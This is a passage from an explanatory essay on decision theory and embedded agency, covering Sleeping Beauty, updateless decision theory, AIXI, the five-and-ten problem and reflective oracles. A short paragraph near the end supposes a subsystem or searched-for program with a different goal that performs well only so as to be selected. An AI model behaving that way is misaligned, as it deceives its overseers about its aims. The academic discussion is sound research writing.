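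The driver goes home only once per trip, so 2/3 still seems right. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* also diagnoses double counting. Milano and Perea reply that the beliefs they assign the driver protect him from combinations of bets certain to lose money. However, he places one of those bets every time he sees an exit. Counting visits is right for bets that pay out at each visit, but that doesn't mean he should count visits when he values the trip itself.

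The driver can also count each trip once and let both choices change together. Piccione and Rubinstein report a result by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern that uses this way of counting. If the driver divides each trip's probability equally between the exits it passes, the plan's value at an exit is V(p) again, so 2/3 remains best. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that evaluating a choice at such an exit requires both a rule for forming beliefs about where the driver is and a view about how one choice affects the other. The trouble comes from combining a rule and a view that don't fit together.

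### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar problem famous in 2000. On Sunday, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed heads, she then sleeps through the rest of the experiment. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

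*Halfers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say 1/3, because waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails and on Tuesday after tails are equally likely and feel the same to her. If someone tells her it is Monday, the thirder's probability of heads rises to 1/2 and the halfer's to 2/3.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks instead what she should do. Every time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since she can't tell her wakings apart, she will make the same choice at each. Suppose that on Sunday she decides to pay x for every coupon. If she cares about her total winnings, the plan is worth

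½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she cares about the average winnings of her wakings, it is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

so she should buy at any price below 1/2. The first price looks like a thirder's and the second like a halfer's, but neither calculation uses her probability on waking. Both use the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2.

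We can't work backwards from her price to her probability either. Suppose she decides on waking and cares about total winnings. A causal decision theorist considers only the coupon in front of her, since buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. An evidential decision theorist takes buying it as evidence that she also buys the other one after tails, much as in Newcomb's problem. The highest price she will pay is then:

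| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A price of 2/3 fits both a thirder who considers one coupon and a halfer who considers both. We therefore can't separate Beauty's probability from her view of which choices go together by looking at her choices, just as we couldn't separate the wife's probability of recovery from the value she placed on money. The evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, as Milano and Perea's driver counted the second exit twice. If she pays 75p for each coupon, she loses an average of 12.5p per experiment.

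*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an argument for thirders that restricts the decisions Sleeping Beauty faces. If the payoffs from her separate choices add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected total, whereas a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. But the argument assumes causal decision theory and that she cares about the total, and it doesn't cover problems where the payoffs don't add up. The philosopher James Shaw has designed one such problem in which, he argues, the halfer chooses correctly and the thirder doesn't.

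### What she values and which choices are linked

Armstrong concludes that people who behave like halfers and people who behave like thirders differ in how they value their other wakings or copies. For example, in one variant of the problem, the experimenters create either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White after heads, with equal probability, and both after tails. The two are identical apart from their names, and each cares only about herself.

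It is still unclear what "herself" covers, so the dispute about probability becomes one about whose losses count as Beauty's. If she doesn't mind what happens to Snow White in a world where Beauty never exists, the coupon is worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she will pay up to 2/3. If she instead identifies with whoever exists after heads, since that person would be just like her, the coupon is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she will pay up to 1/2.

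Someone who cares about averages also has to decide whom to include in the average. If Beauty includes ten people who are not in the experiment, the most she will pay rises from 1/2 to about 0.65, and it approaches 2/3 as she includes more. Halfers face a similar difficulty, because their probabilities can depend on which observers they compare themselves with.

All this assumes that Beauty can treat her choices as *linked*, meaning that she does the same thing on both wakings. This is safe for identical copies. For agents who differ, Armstrong recommends accepting a link if believing in it would make it true, provided the others would do the same. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to add 5p to its value. They can assume they will make the same choice if the price is below 66.7p or above 71.7p. Between those prices, the assumption might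 be self-defeating, because one may like the colour and the other may not.

Armstrong applies the same method to Nick Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a universe with a trillion trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder concludes that this theory is almost certainly true, because he is far more likely to exist if it is. On Armstrong's account, a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, since he wins only once if the larger universe is real. One who cares about everyone's total winnings should bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, even if he is no more confident that it exists, because all the philosophers like him there would win too.

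Caring about average welfare can also look like pessimism. Suppose one event would save humanity, so that 200 billion people live in all instead of 100 billion, and that this event and an unrelated one each have a probability of 1/2. Someone who wants to raise average welfare accepts these probabilities but values £1 paid if the unrelated event happens 50% more than £1 paid if humanity is saved, because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people.

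These restatements work well for bets, but Beauty might wake with nothing to buy and still wonder how the coin landed. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool here, because the usual ways of testing it give conflicting answers. If we repeat the experiment many times, heads comes up in half of the experiments but at only a third of the wakings, so halfers and thirders can each claim to be accurate. Anyone who thinks of belief as a state of mind, and not just a guide to betting, will still want to know what Beauty should believe.

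A causal decision theorist can also reject Armstrong's links, since nothing Beauty does on Monday causes her choice on Tuesday. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want their future copies to respect such links. This is persuasive if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, but less so for people the experimenters have just created, because they have no earlier self to make the commitment.

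### Choosing a policy before the evidence

The driver at the bar and Beauty on Sunday both do well by choosing a policy in advance and sticking to it. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, proposed in 2009, makes this the general rule. An agent finds the policy that is best according to her beliefs before she received any evidence, then does what it prescribes for the evidence she has. For the driver, that policy is to continue with probability 2/3. The calculation doesn't use the probability that he is at the first exit. Dai acknowledges in a comment that this omission makes the solution less satisfying as an account of belief.

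In ordinary decisions, the theory prescribes the same act as the usual method of updating on evidence and then choosing. Suppose our walker will hear a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. Before hearing it, she assigns probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to rain with a forecast of rain, and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to a dry day with a forecast of rain. Her policy for a forecast of rain matters only in these two cases. Taking the umbrella contributes 0.56 × 5 = 2.8 to the policy's value, and leaving it contributes 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. If she updates first, her probability of rain is 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, so taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it about 1.4. These values are the previous two divided by 0.56, so taking the umbrella is better under both methods.

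Choosing a policy in advance and choosing each action after seeing the evidence can lead to different actions when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once she sees tails, paying only costs her $100. An agent who updates on the evidence therefore refuses, while an updateless agent follows the policy that was best before the toss and pays.

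Her refusal isn't obviously a mistake. If she could have bound herself before the toss, she should have, but she may not have known about the game until the predictor asked for the money. The updateless agent has to act on a promise she would have made, even if she never made it. The theory is also hard to put into practice. Savage thought it ridiculous to expect people to choose one plan for their whole lives, and an updateless agent's plan has to cover even the possible lives she already knows are not hers.

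### Probability as a measure of caring

After the coin lands tails, the updateless agent knows it didn't land heads, but she still gives the heads world a weight of 1/2 when she decides. That weight can't be her current belief that the coin landed heads. We could call it a belief she used to have. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers another answer, that it measures how much she cares about what happens in that world.

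Dai compares four views of what the weights on possible worlds represent:

- One world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Worlds can be real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

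Dai leans towards the fourth view because of a problem that affects all of them. An agent's weights before she has any evidence should reflect total ignorance, but any choice of weights seems to contain information. For example, if we give more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate, we have to pick a programming language, and we have no basis for picking one if we are totally ignorant. Arbitrariness seems like a defect in a belief but is easier to accept in a preference, since people are allowed to care about different things.

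This reading is mathematically possible, as state-dependent utility was, because choices between acts determine only the product of a world's weight and its utility.

One commenter objects that this would make the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist a matter of taste. Dai replies that the right decisions still depend lawfully on what the agent cares about, and that choosing the initial weights would become a task for moral philosophy. This answers the charge that anything goes, but if two people have seen the same evidence and differ only in their initial weights, we would lose the ability to say that one of them is wrong about the world.

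The commenter also asks why anyone should care about worlds where things go badly, when it would be more pleasant to put all the weight on worlds where every wish comes true. Dai answers that people don't in fact care only about those worlds. Suppose someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you still wouldn't spend all your money on lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where you win, you already care about the worlds where you lose. Most people do seem to care about them, but this gives no argument against someone who cares only about the worlds where she wins. On the ordinary view, we can tell her that she will almost certainly lose, but on Dai's view we can only tell her that she is neglecting the many worlds where she loses.

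Learning from experience is another difficulty. The commenter recalls wishing hard for things when younger. Nothing happened, and the commenter takes this as evidence about what kind of world people live in. An updateless agent can respond to such failures, since her policy can specify what to do after a wish fails, just as the walker's specifies what to do after a forecast of rain. But she can't call the failure a surprise if her weights were never expectations. Getting soaked gave the walker a reason to revise her prediction but not her preference, and a theory that treats predictions as a kind of caring has to explain this difference.

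Finally, an agent's values may also depend on her evidence. People learn what they care about partly through experience, so someone who imagines herself before she had any may no longer know what she wants. She could choose a policy that serves whatever values she might turn out to have, but she would then need a way to compare the utilities of her possible future selves, just as a modeller who adds up different people's utilities needs a way to compare them.

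## What new problems arise when the agent is part of its environment?

Savage's table, the reinforcement-learning loop and Cartesian frames all draw a boundary between the agent and whatever it acts on. Real agents are inside the world they reason about. They are made of the same material as everything else, they are much smaller than the world, and other things in it may be able to predict or copy them. Researchers call an agent modelled this way *embedded*. The difficulties are easiest to see if we start with AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal agent that is not embedded.

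### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI takes an action a and then receives an observation o and a reward r. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing these observations and rewards in response to its actions. AIXI uses the usual simplicity prior, which gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). AIXI drops any program that conflicts with what it has observed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step k as

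aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum adds the weights of the programs that would produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards. The earlier sums run over what AIXI might observe at each step up to the final step m. Each "max" picks the best action at that step.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives none. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the right button gives a reward of 3 and the left button gives none. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one step to go, the expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left.

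Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a video game player named Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

### Why AIXI cannot model its equal

Now put two AIXI agents in the same world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why neither can represent the world it is in. The argument has four steps:

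1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program produces rising lower bounds that converge on the right value, but it may never be able to tell how close it is.
2. To choose an action, AIXI has to compare averages over all these environments. No program can approximate its choices from below, because an action that is behind at one stage of the calculation may overtake the other later.
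3. What one agent observes depends on what the other does, so each agent's environment includes choices that no program can approximate in this way.
4. That environment is therefore not among the agent's hypotheses. It has a weight of zero, and no evidence can raise a weight of zero.

Game theorists know this as the *grain of truth* problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players of a repeated game learn to predict each other, and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, if each initially gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. Two AIXI agents don't meet this condition.

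Adding the missing hypothesis does not help. If we add the second player's strategy to the first player's hypotheses, the first player's best strategy may change to one the second player has never considered. Adding that strategy to the second player's hypotheses may change the second player's best strategy, and so on. We need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

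Small sets of this kind are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a certain date, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's date, one of these strategies is a best response. But a player with these beliefs assigns zero probability to an opponent who cooperates again after a defection.

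Demski and Garrabrant point out that even when the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses, AIXI never predicts much worse than any computable method. If a method has a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total logarithmic loss exceeds that method's by at most 10 bits, however long it runs. But the known proofs that AIXI *acts* well require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

The agent's beliefs may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds, a surplus of ten heads makes it favour 60% by about 58 to 1, and a surplus of ten tails makes it favour 40% just as strongly. If the tosses continue forever, the agent will keep switching between confidence in these two false hypotheses.

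### Taking $5 instead of $10

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei chooses by picking the input to the game that gives the best output. Emmy's act is one of the facts about her world, so if she knows enough about herself, she may be able to deduce what she will do. Her other options are then logically impossible, and it is unclear how she should compare her act with them.

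Their main example is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though $10 is obviously more.

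The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement is provable, then it is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find a proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
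3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this by going through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent doesn't take the $10, so the statement it proved, "if I take the $10, I get $0", is true in the logician's sense. So is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". The agent's mistake is to treat such a statement as information about what *would* happen if it took the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent makes the statement true by acting on the proof.

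Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real agent has to stop searching. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and time, so limited resources don't rule out this kind of self-fulfilling proof. Critch shows that the theorem also has a beneficial use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where programs that can write proofs about each other can both cooperate.

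Another possible cause is the agent's rule, which treats the two bills differently. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what each act leads to, starting with the shortest, and uses the first proof it finds to choose a bill. It then takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But if we rewrite the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the honest proof gets longer. The self-fulfilling proof doesn't get much longer, so the agent may find it first.

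### Uncertainty and experiment

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has the same problem as the cook who had ruled out two of her acts, because Jeffrey's formula divides by zero for any act the agent is certain not to perform. We could avoid the division by zero by leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, but its expectations might still be absurd.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10 to a working agent, and being damaged is worth −100. Going right is then strong evidence of damage, so its desirability is about −100. The agent goes left every time and never learns that the right path would be worth 10.

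A causal decision theorist would reply that going right is worth about 10 because it doesn't cause the damage. That is correct, but the agent can conclude this only if it already knows what its acts cause. It is hard to see how the agent could learn this about an act it never performs.

One solution is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This usually works, but doing something once at random can have different results from doing it regularly. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an agent whose normal policy is to steal. An agent that learned from its random thefts might wrongly conclude that stealing regularly would be profitable.

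The right answer to the five-and-ten problem is obvious from outside, because we have described a world with a gap where the agent goes and can imagine filling it with an agent that takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that making this gap is most of the work of finding the answer, and that an agent inside the world can't make it in the same way. They take seriously the possibility that there are no correct answers about what would happen if an agent did something it won't do. But people reliably take the $10, so a theory of choice should explain how they do it.

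### Larger worlds, successors and parts

Emmy also can't hold an exact model of her world in her head, because the model would have to include her head and therefore itself. Even with unlimited memory, an accurate model may be impossible. For example, if builders will see our map of a road's final route and then build the road somewhere else, any map we draw will be wrong.

This is a problem for updateless decision theory too. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice is equally likely to receive a high or a low card, and she can show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing when she has one, but Bob can infer that any card she hides is high. She then loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless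 Alice therefore hides even a low card. But to follow such a policy in general, she would have to foresee every situation she might meet, and an agent much smaller than its world will meet situations it never imagined.

An embedded agent may also be able to rewrite itself or build a more intelligent successor. Before handing over control, it would want to know that the successor's conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem is an obstacle even if both use the same formal system. If the agent could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, it could prove every statement, including 1 = 2. The successor, in turn, has to work out what its less intelligent creator wanted from behaviour that fits many different goals.

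Finally, an embedded agent has parts, and these may have their own aims. An agent that wants to save the world might create a subsystem to raise money. If the subsystem cares only about money, it may propose plans that raise a lot of it and ruin the world. An agent can also create a subsystem with different aims by accident. If it searches through a huge number of programs for one that performs well, it may find one that has a different goal and performs well only because this helps it to be selected.

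Demski and Garrabrant present these as four aspects of one problem, which models leave out when they separate the agent from the world. Their claim is most convincing for choosing an act and for modelling a larger world. AIXI's hypotheses don't include its own reasoning, so it can't prove anything about its next act, and AIXI is bigger than any world it considers. The other two problems are older. Owners of firms have long had to trust managers who know more than they do, and a sales department may pursue sales at the expense of profit. The new difficulty is that the agent has to solve these problems for its own reasoning.

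### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) addresses the problem of an agent modelling another agent as capable as itself. It starts with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have read each other's code. They can't both predict correctly, because whichever was going to lose would switch. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

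One solution is an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs in these questions can consult the same oracle.

A program can query an oracle about whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. An oracle that can answer at random avoids this contradiction, but only by answering yes half the time, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

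An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

[u(act 1) − u(act 0) + 1] / 2

where u is the expected utility of an act on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether this probability is above one half and performs act 1 if the answer is yes. For example, let act 1 be taking the $10, with a utility of 1, and act 0 be taking the $5, with a utility of 0.5. The probability is 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. It doesn't have to run anyone else's code, so two such agents can reason about each other without getting stuck.

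Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist mathematically and that agents who use them to choose actions always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time. The theory doesn't need a separate list of players because it treats other agents as part of the environment.

This does not solve the five-and-ten problem, though. The agent takes the $10 only because Fallenstein and colleagues give it a model of what would happen after each act. They also don't explain which equilibrium agents should play. They prove that every equilibrium corresponds to some oracle, so in Hi-Lo one oracle leads both players to choose High and another leads both to choose Low.

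Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem by constructing a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. If players start with suitable beliefs over this set and know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, they can reach a similar result by *Thompson sampling*, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. An ordinary program can approximate these strategies as closely as we like, but it can't compute how close its current approximation is.

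The players all have to use the same oracle, and it is unclear how agents who have never met would come to share one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think the approach is underappreciated but name another serious limitation. Its agents still have unlimited computing power, so they can already compute everything they need and have no reason to make themselves faster. It is therefore unclear what the theory implies about agents that improve themselves.

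### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Reflective oracles put other agents inside the environment, but each agent still has to be told which observations are its own. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so to predict what a particular camera will show, we need extra rules that specify where the camera is and how the physical state of the world determines its pixels. AIXI has to include these rules in each of its hypotheses, which makes the hypotheses longer.

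Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* to model agents that are part of their environment. Each hypothesis describes both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the physical world is running. An agent can locate itself by finding where the world runs the agent's own program.

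The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. This suits an agent smaller than its world, because the agent can have a hypothesis about part of the world and leave the rest open. The bridge transform also needs hypotheses that leave things open, because with ordinary probabilities it implies that the world is running nearly every program all the time.

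The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Roughly, the agent can never consider a world worse because more computations run in it. For example, an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and a green room must rank experiencing neither as the worst outcome and experiencing both as the best. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome. Many people think that some lives are worse than no life, so the theory seems unable to describe their preferences. The known ways around this problem also have odd consequences.

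### Agents that predict themselves

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions along with its observations, using the same simplicity-weighted hypotheses for both. Wyeth and Hutter study this agent, which they call *joint AIXI*, in a very simple world where each reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule.

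The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The failure also depends on a technicality. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns environments that involve chance.

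Meulemans and colleagues build a more general theory of agents that predict themselves. Their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which gives probabilities both for what the agent will do and for what it will observe. After choosing an action a, the agent updates the weight w of each universe λ even before it sees the result:

new w(λ) = w(λ) · λ(a) / ρ(a)

Here λ(a) is the probability that the universe gave to the action, and ρ(a) is the weighted average of these probabilities over all universes.

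Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with Gold's payoffs: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 if only one defects. It thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise the opponent is a stranger who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent's choice tells it nothing about whether it faces a copy, its expectations are:

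| | Chance that the opponent cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The agent therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever the chance of facing a copy was above one third. An agent that thought the opponent's choice was independent of its own would expect to gain 1 by defecting.

This is the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem in a different setting, and causal decision theorists will object that the agent's choice doesn't affect what its copy does. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it allows new kinds of cooperation and fits current AI models, which learn to predict what usually follows what. They also argue that a rational agent should expect similarity between agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a preference for simplicity favours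 it.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions about itself and others converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent and therefore depends on the agent's own beliefs. Changing the weights the agent initially gives to possible universes may change what it does, and so change which universe is the true one. They show that suitable hypotheses exist, using either reflective oracles or their own *reflective universal inductor*.

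The theory avoids dividing by zero by assuming that the agent never gives any action a probability of zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. The calculation can still give an unreasonable answer. If the agent is almost certain that it won't take an action, its view of what would follow depends on the few universes in which it does, just as the agent on the left path associated going right with damaged circuits.

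Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an agent separate from its environment could make exactly the same choices as an embedded agent, if its only hypothesis were the environment that the embedded agent's predictions imply. Splitting each universe into an agent and an environment would not generally work, because the agent's actions would no longer be evidence about which universe it was in. So we can still describe the behaviour with a boundary, but only by saying that the agent is certain of one strange environment, in which cooperating seems to make others cooperate. The two agents would behave differently if they explored by Thompson sampling, because the embedded agent could sample from several hypotheses and the separate agent has only one.

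### An agent made of cells

None of these theories limits the agent's size. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a limit. It models the environment as an infinite computer in which each part changes according to the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can run any program, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent.

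Predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing 9 cells, and predicting it two steps ahead requires knowing 25. An agent's surroundings therefore affect it only through the cells around its edge, at least for a short time. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with these cells as its inputs is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that sees only part of an infinite environment. The usual loop between agent and environment then follows from the physics of this world and does not have to be assumed, although the modeller still chooses which patch of cells to call the agent.

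An agent that is part of its environment is always smaller than that environment, so it may do better to keep learning than to look for one final solution. Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's ability to keep learning with *interactivity*, which is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. They compare the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. If the errors were 0.2 and 0.5, for example, continued learning would reduce the error by 0.3. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks sustained interactivity poorly, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they got larger.

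This approach accounts for the agent's small size but doesn't solve the problem of choice, since it doesn't explain how an agent should evaluate acts it won't perform. Interactivity is also an odd goal, because an agent could get a high score by continually finding new patterns to learn without achieving anything anyone wants.

### Where separation does little harm

Theories that separate the agent from its world remain useful. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a tractable first approximation to real agents, and much of statistics and economics relies on it. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the technical difficulties of joint AIXI justify Hutter's decision to treat actions separately from observations. Marks considers embedded models more realistic but awkward for approximating ideal agents. Demski and Garrabrant agree that AIXI helps explain how real agents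 learn from evidence when their hypotheses are good enough. But they argue that embedded agents face some problems that are different in kind, which an approximate solution to AIXI's problem would not solve.

The separation matters more when something in the environment predicts what the agent will do. The weather doesn't depend on predictions of whether the walker will take her umbrella, and she can decide without modelling her own brain, so we lose almost nothing by treating her as outside her environment. But suppose a friend who knows her well leaves a spare umbrella along her route whenever he expects her to forget hers. Her decision is then evidence about whether the spare is there, and to work out what he expects, she has to think about how she makes decisions.

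## When should a distinction be kept and when replaced?

A distinction that a modeller could have drawn differently may still be the best one, but there should be some reason for drawing it at all. In 2009 Wei Dai asked what the reason is for distinguishing beliefs from values.

### Why minds might split beliefs from values

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai separates two puzzles. The first is why people's preferences have the structure that expected utility needs. They seem to satisfy *independence*, at least roughly, meaning that what someone wants to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what would happen in the others. Suppose a person will get an apple or an orange after a coin toss. She would violate independence if she wanted the fruit after heads to differ from the fruit after tails, even though she will only see one result. We could not then score each result separately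 and average the scores. Dai doubts the usual explanation for independence, that a trader could exploit people who violate it, because exploiting someone seems to require circular preferences, which such people need not have.

The second puzzle is why a mind would store its preferences as a probability and a utility when, as Nesov showed, two probability functions would do as well. Dai's tentative answer is that it takes less work. Suppose the walker hears a forecast of rain that is right 80% of the time. In the table, P is her probability, and Q is her probability multiplied by her utility and rescaled to add up to 1:

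| | Utility | P before | P after | Q before | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it, rain | 5 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Take it, no rain | 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Leave it, rain | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it, no rain | 10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

If she stores P and Q, she has to revise both. If she stores P and the utilities, she revises only P.

This explains why a mind would store one probability function instead of two, but not which one. Bolker's theorem also let us describe the walker as giving rain a probability of 0.48 and valuing the umbrella at 7.4. The utilities in that description would also stay fixed after a forecast.

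Dai's second suggestion is that evolution may have favoured people who share a *prior*, the probabilities they hold before seeing evidence, and who differ mainly in their utilities. Such people can exchange conclusions instead of evidence. If the walker and her friend both start from a 60% chance of rain, a friend who has heard the forecast can just tell her that the chance is now 86%. But if she had started from 48%, the same forecast should raise her estimate only to 79%, and she couldn't work that out from the friend's figure without knowing the friend's prior.

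These are plausible reasons for creatures that learn and talk to keep beliefs separate from values, though people plainly don't all share a prior. They don't show that every brain separates the two. One commenter argues that evolution keeps values fixed, because an animal that revised its interest in food or sex would leave fewer descendants. Another replies with the example of a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker for barking. The dog may now believe that barking leads to pain, or its brain may simply have weakened the connections that lead to barking. It is unclear whether that weakening is a change of belief or of value.

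### Correcting beliefs while respecting values

Nesov told Dai that the choice of representation is not very interesting, because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Dai replied that it matters for *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI to work out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would correct people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. Its decisions would therefore depend on which part of each preference it counted as belief.

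Suppose an adviser knows that the chance of rain is 45%, whatever the walker does, and wants to correct her beliefs while leaving her values alone. On the original description, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so she should leave it. On the other description, taking it is worth 7.4 and leaving it is again worth 5.5, so she should take it. The two descriptions fit exactly the same preferences, but they lead to opposite advice once the adviser corrects only the beliefs.

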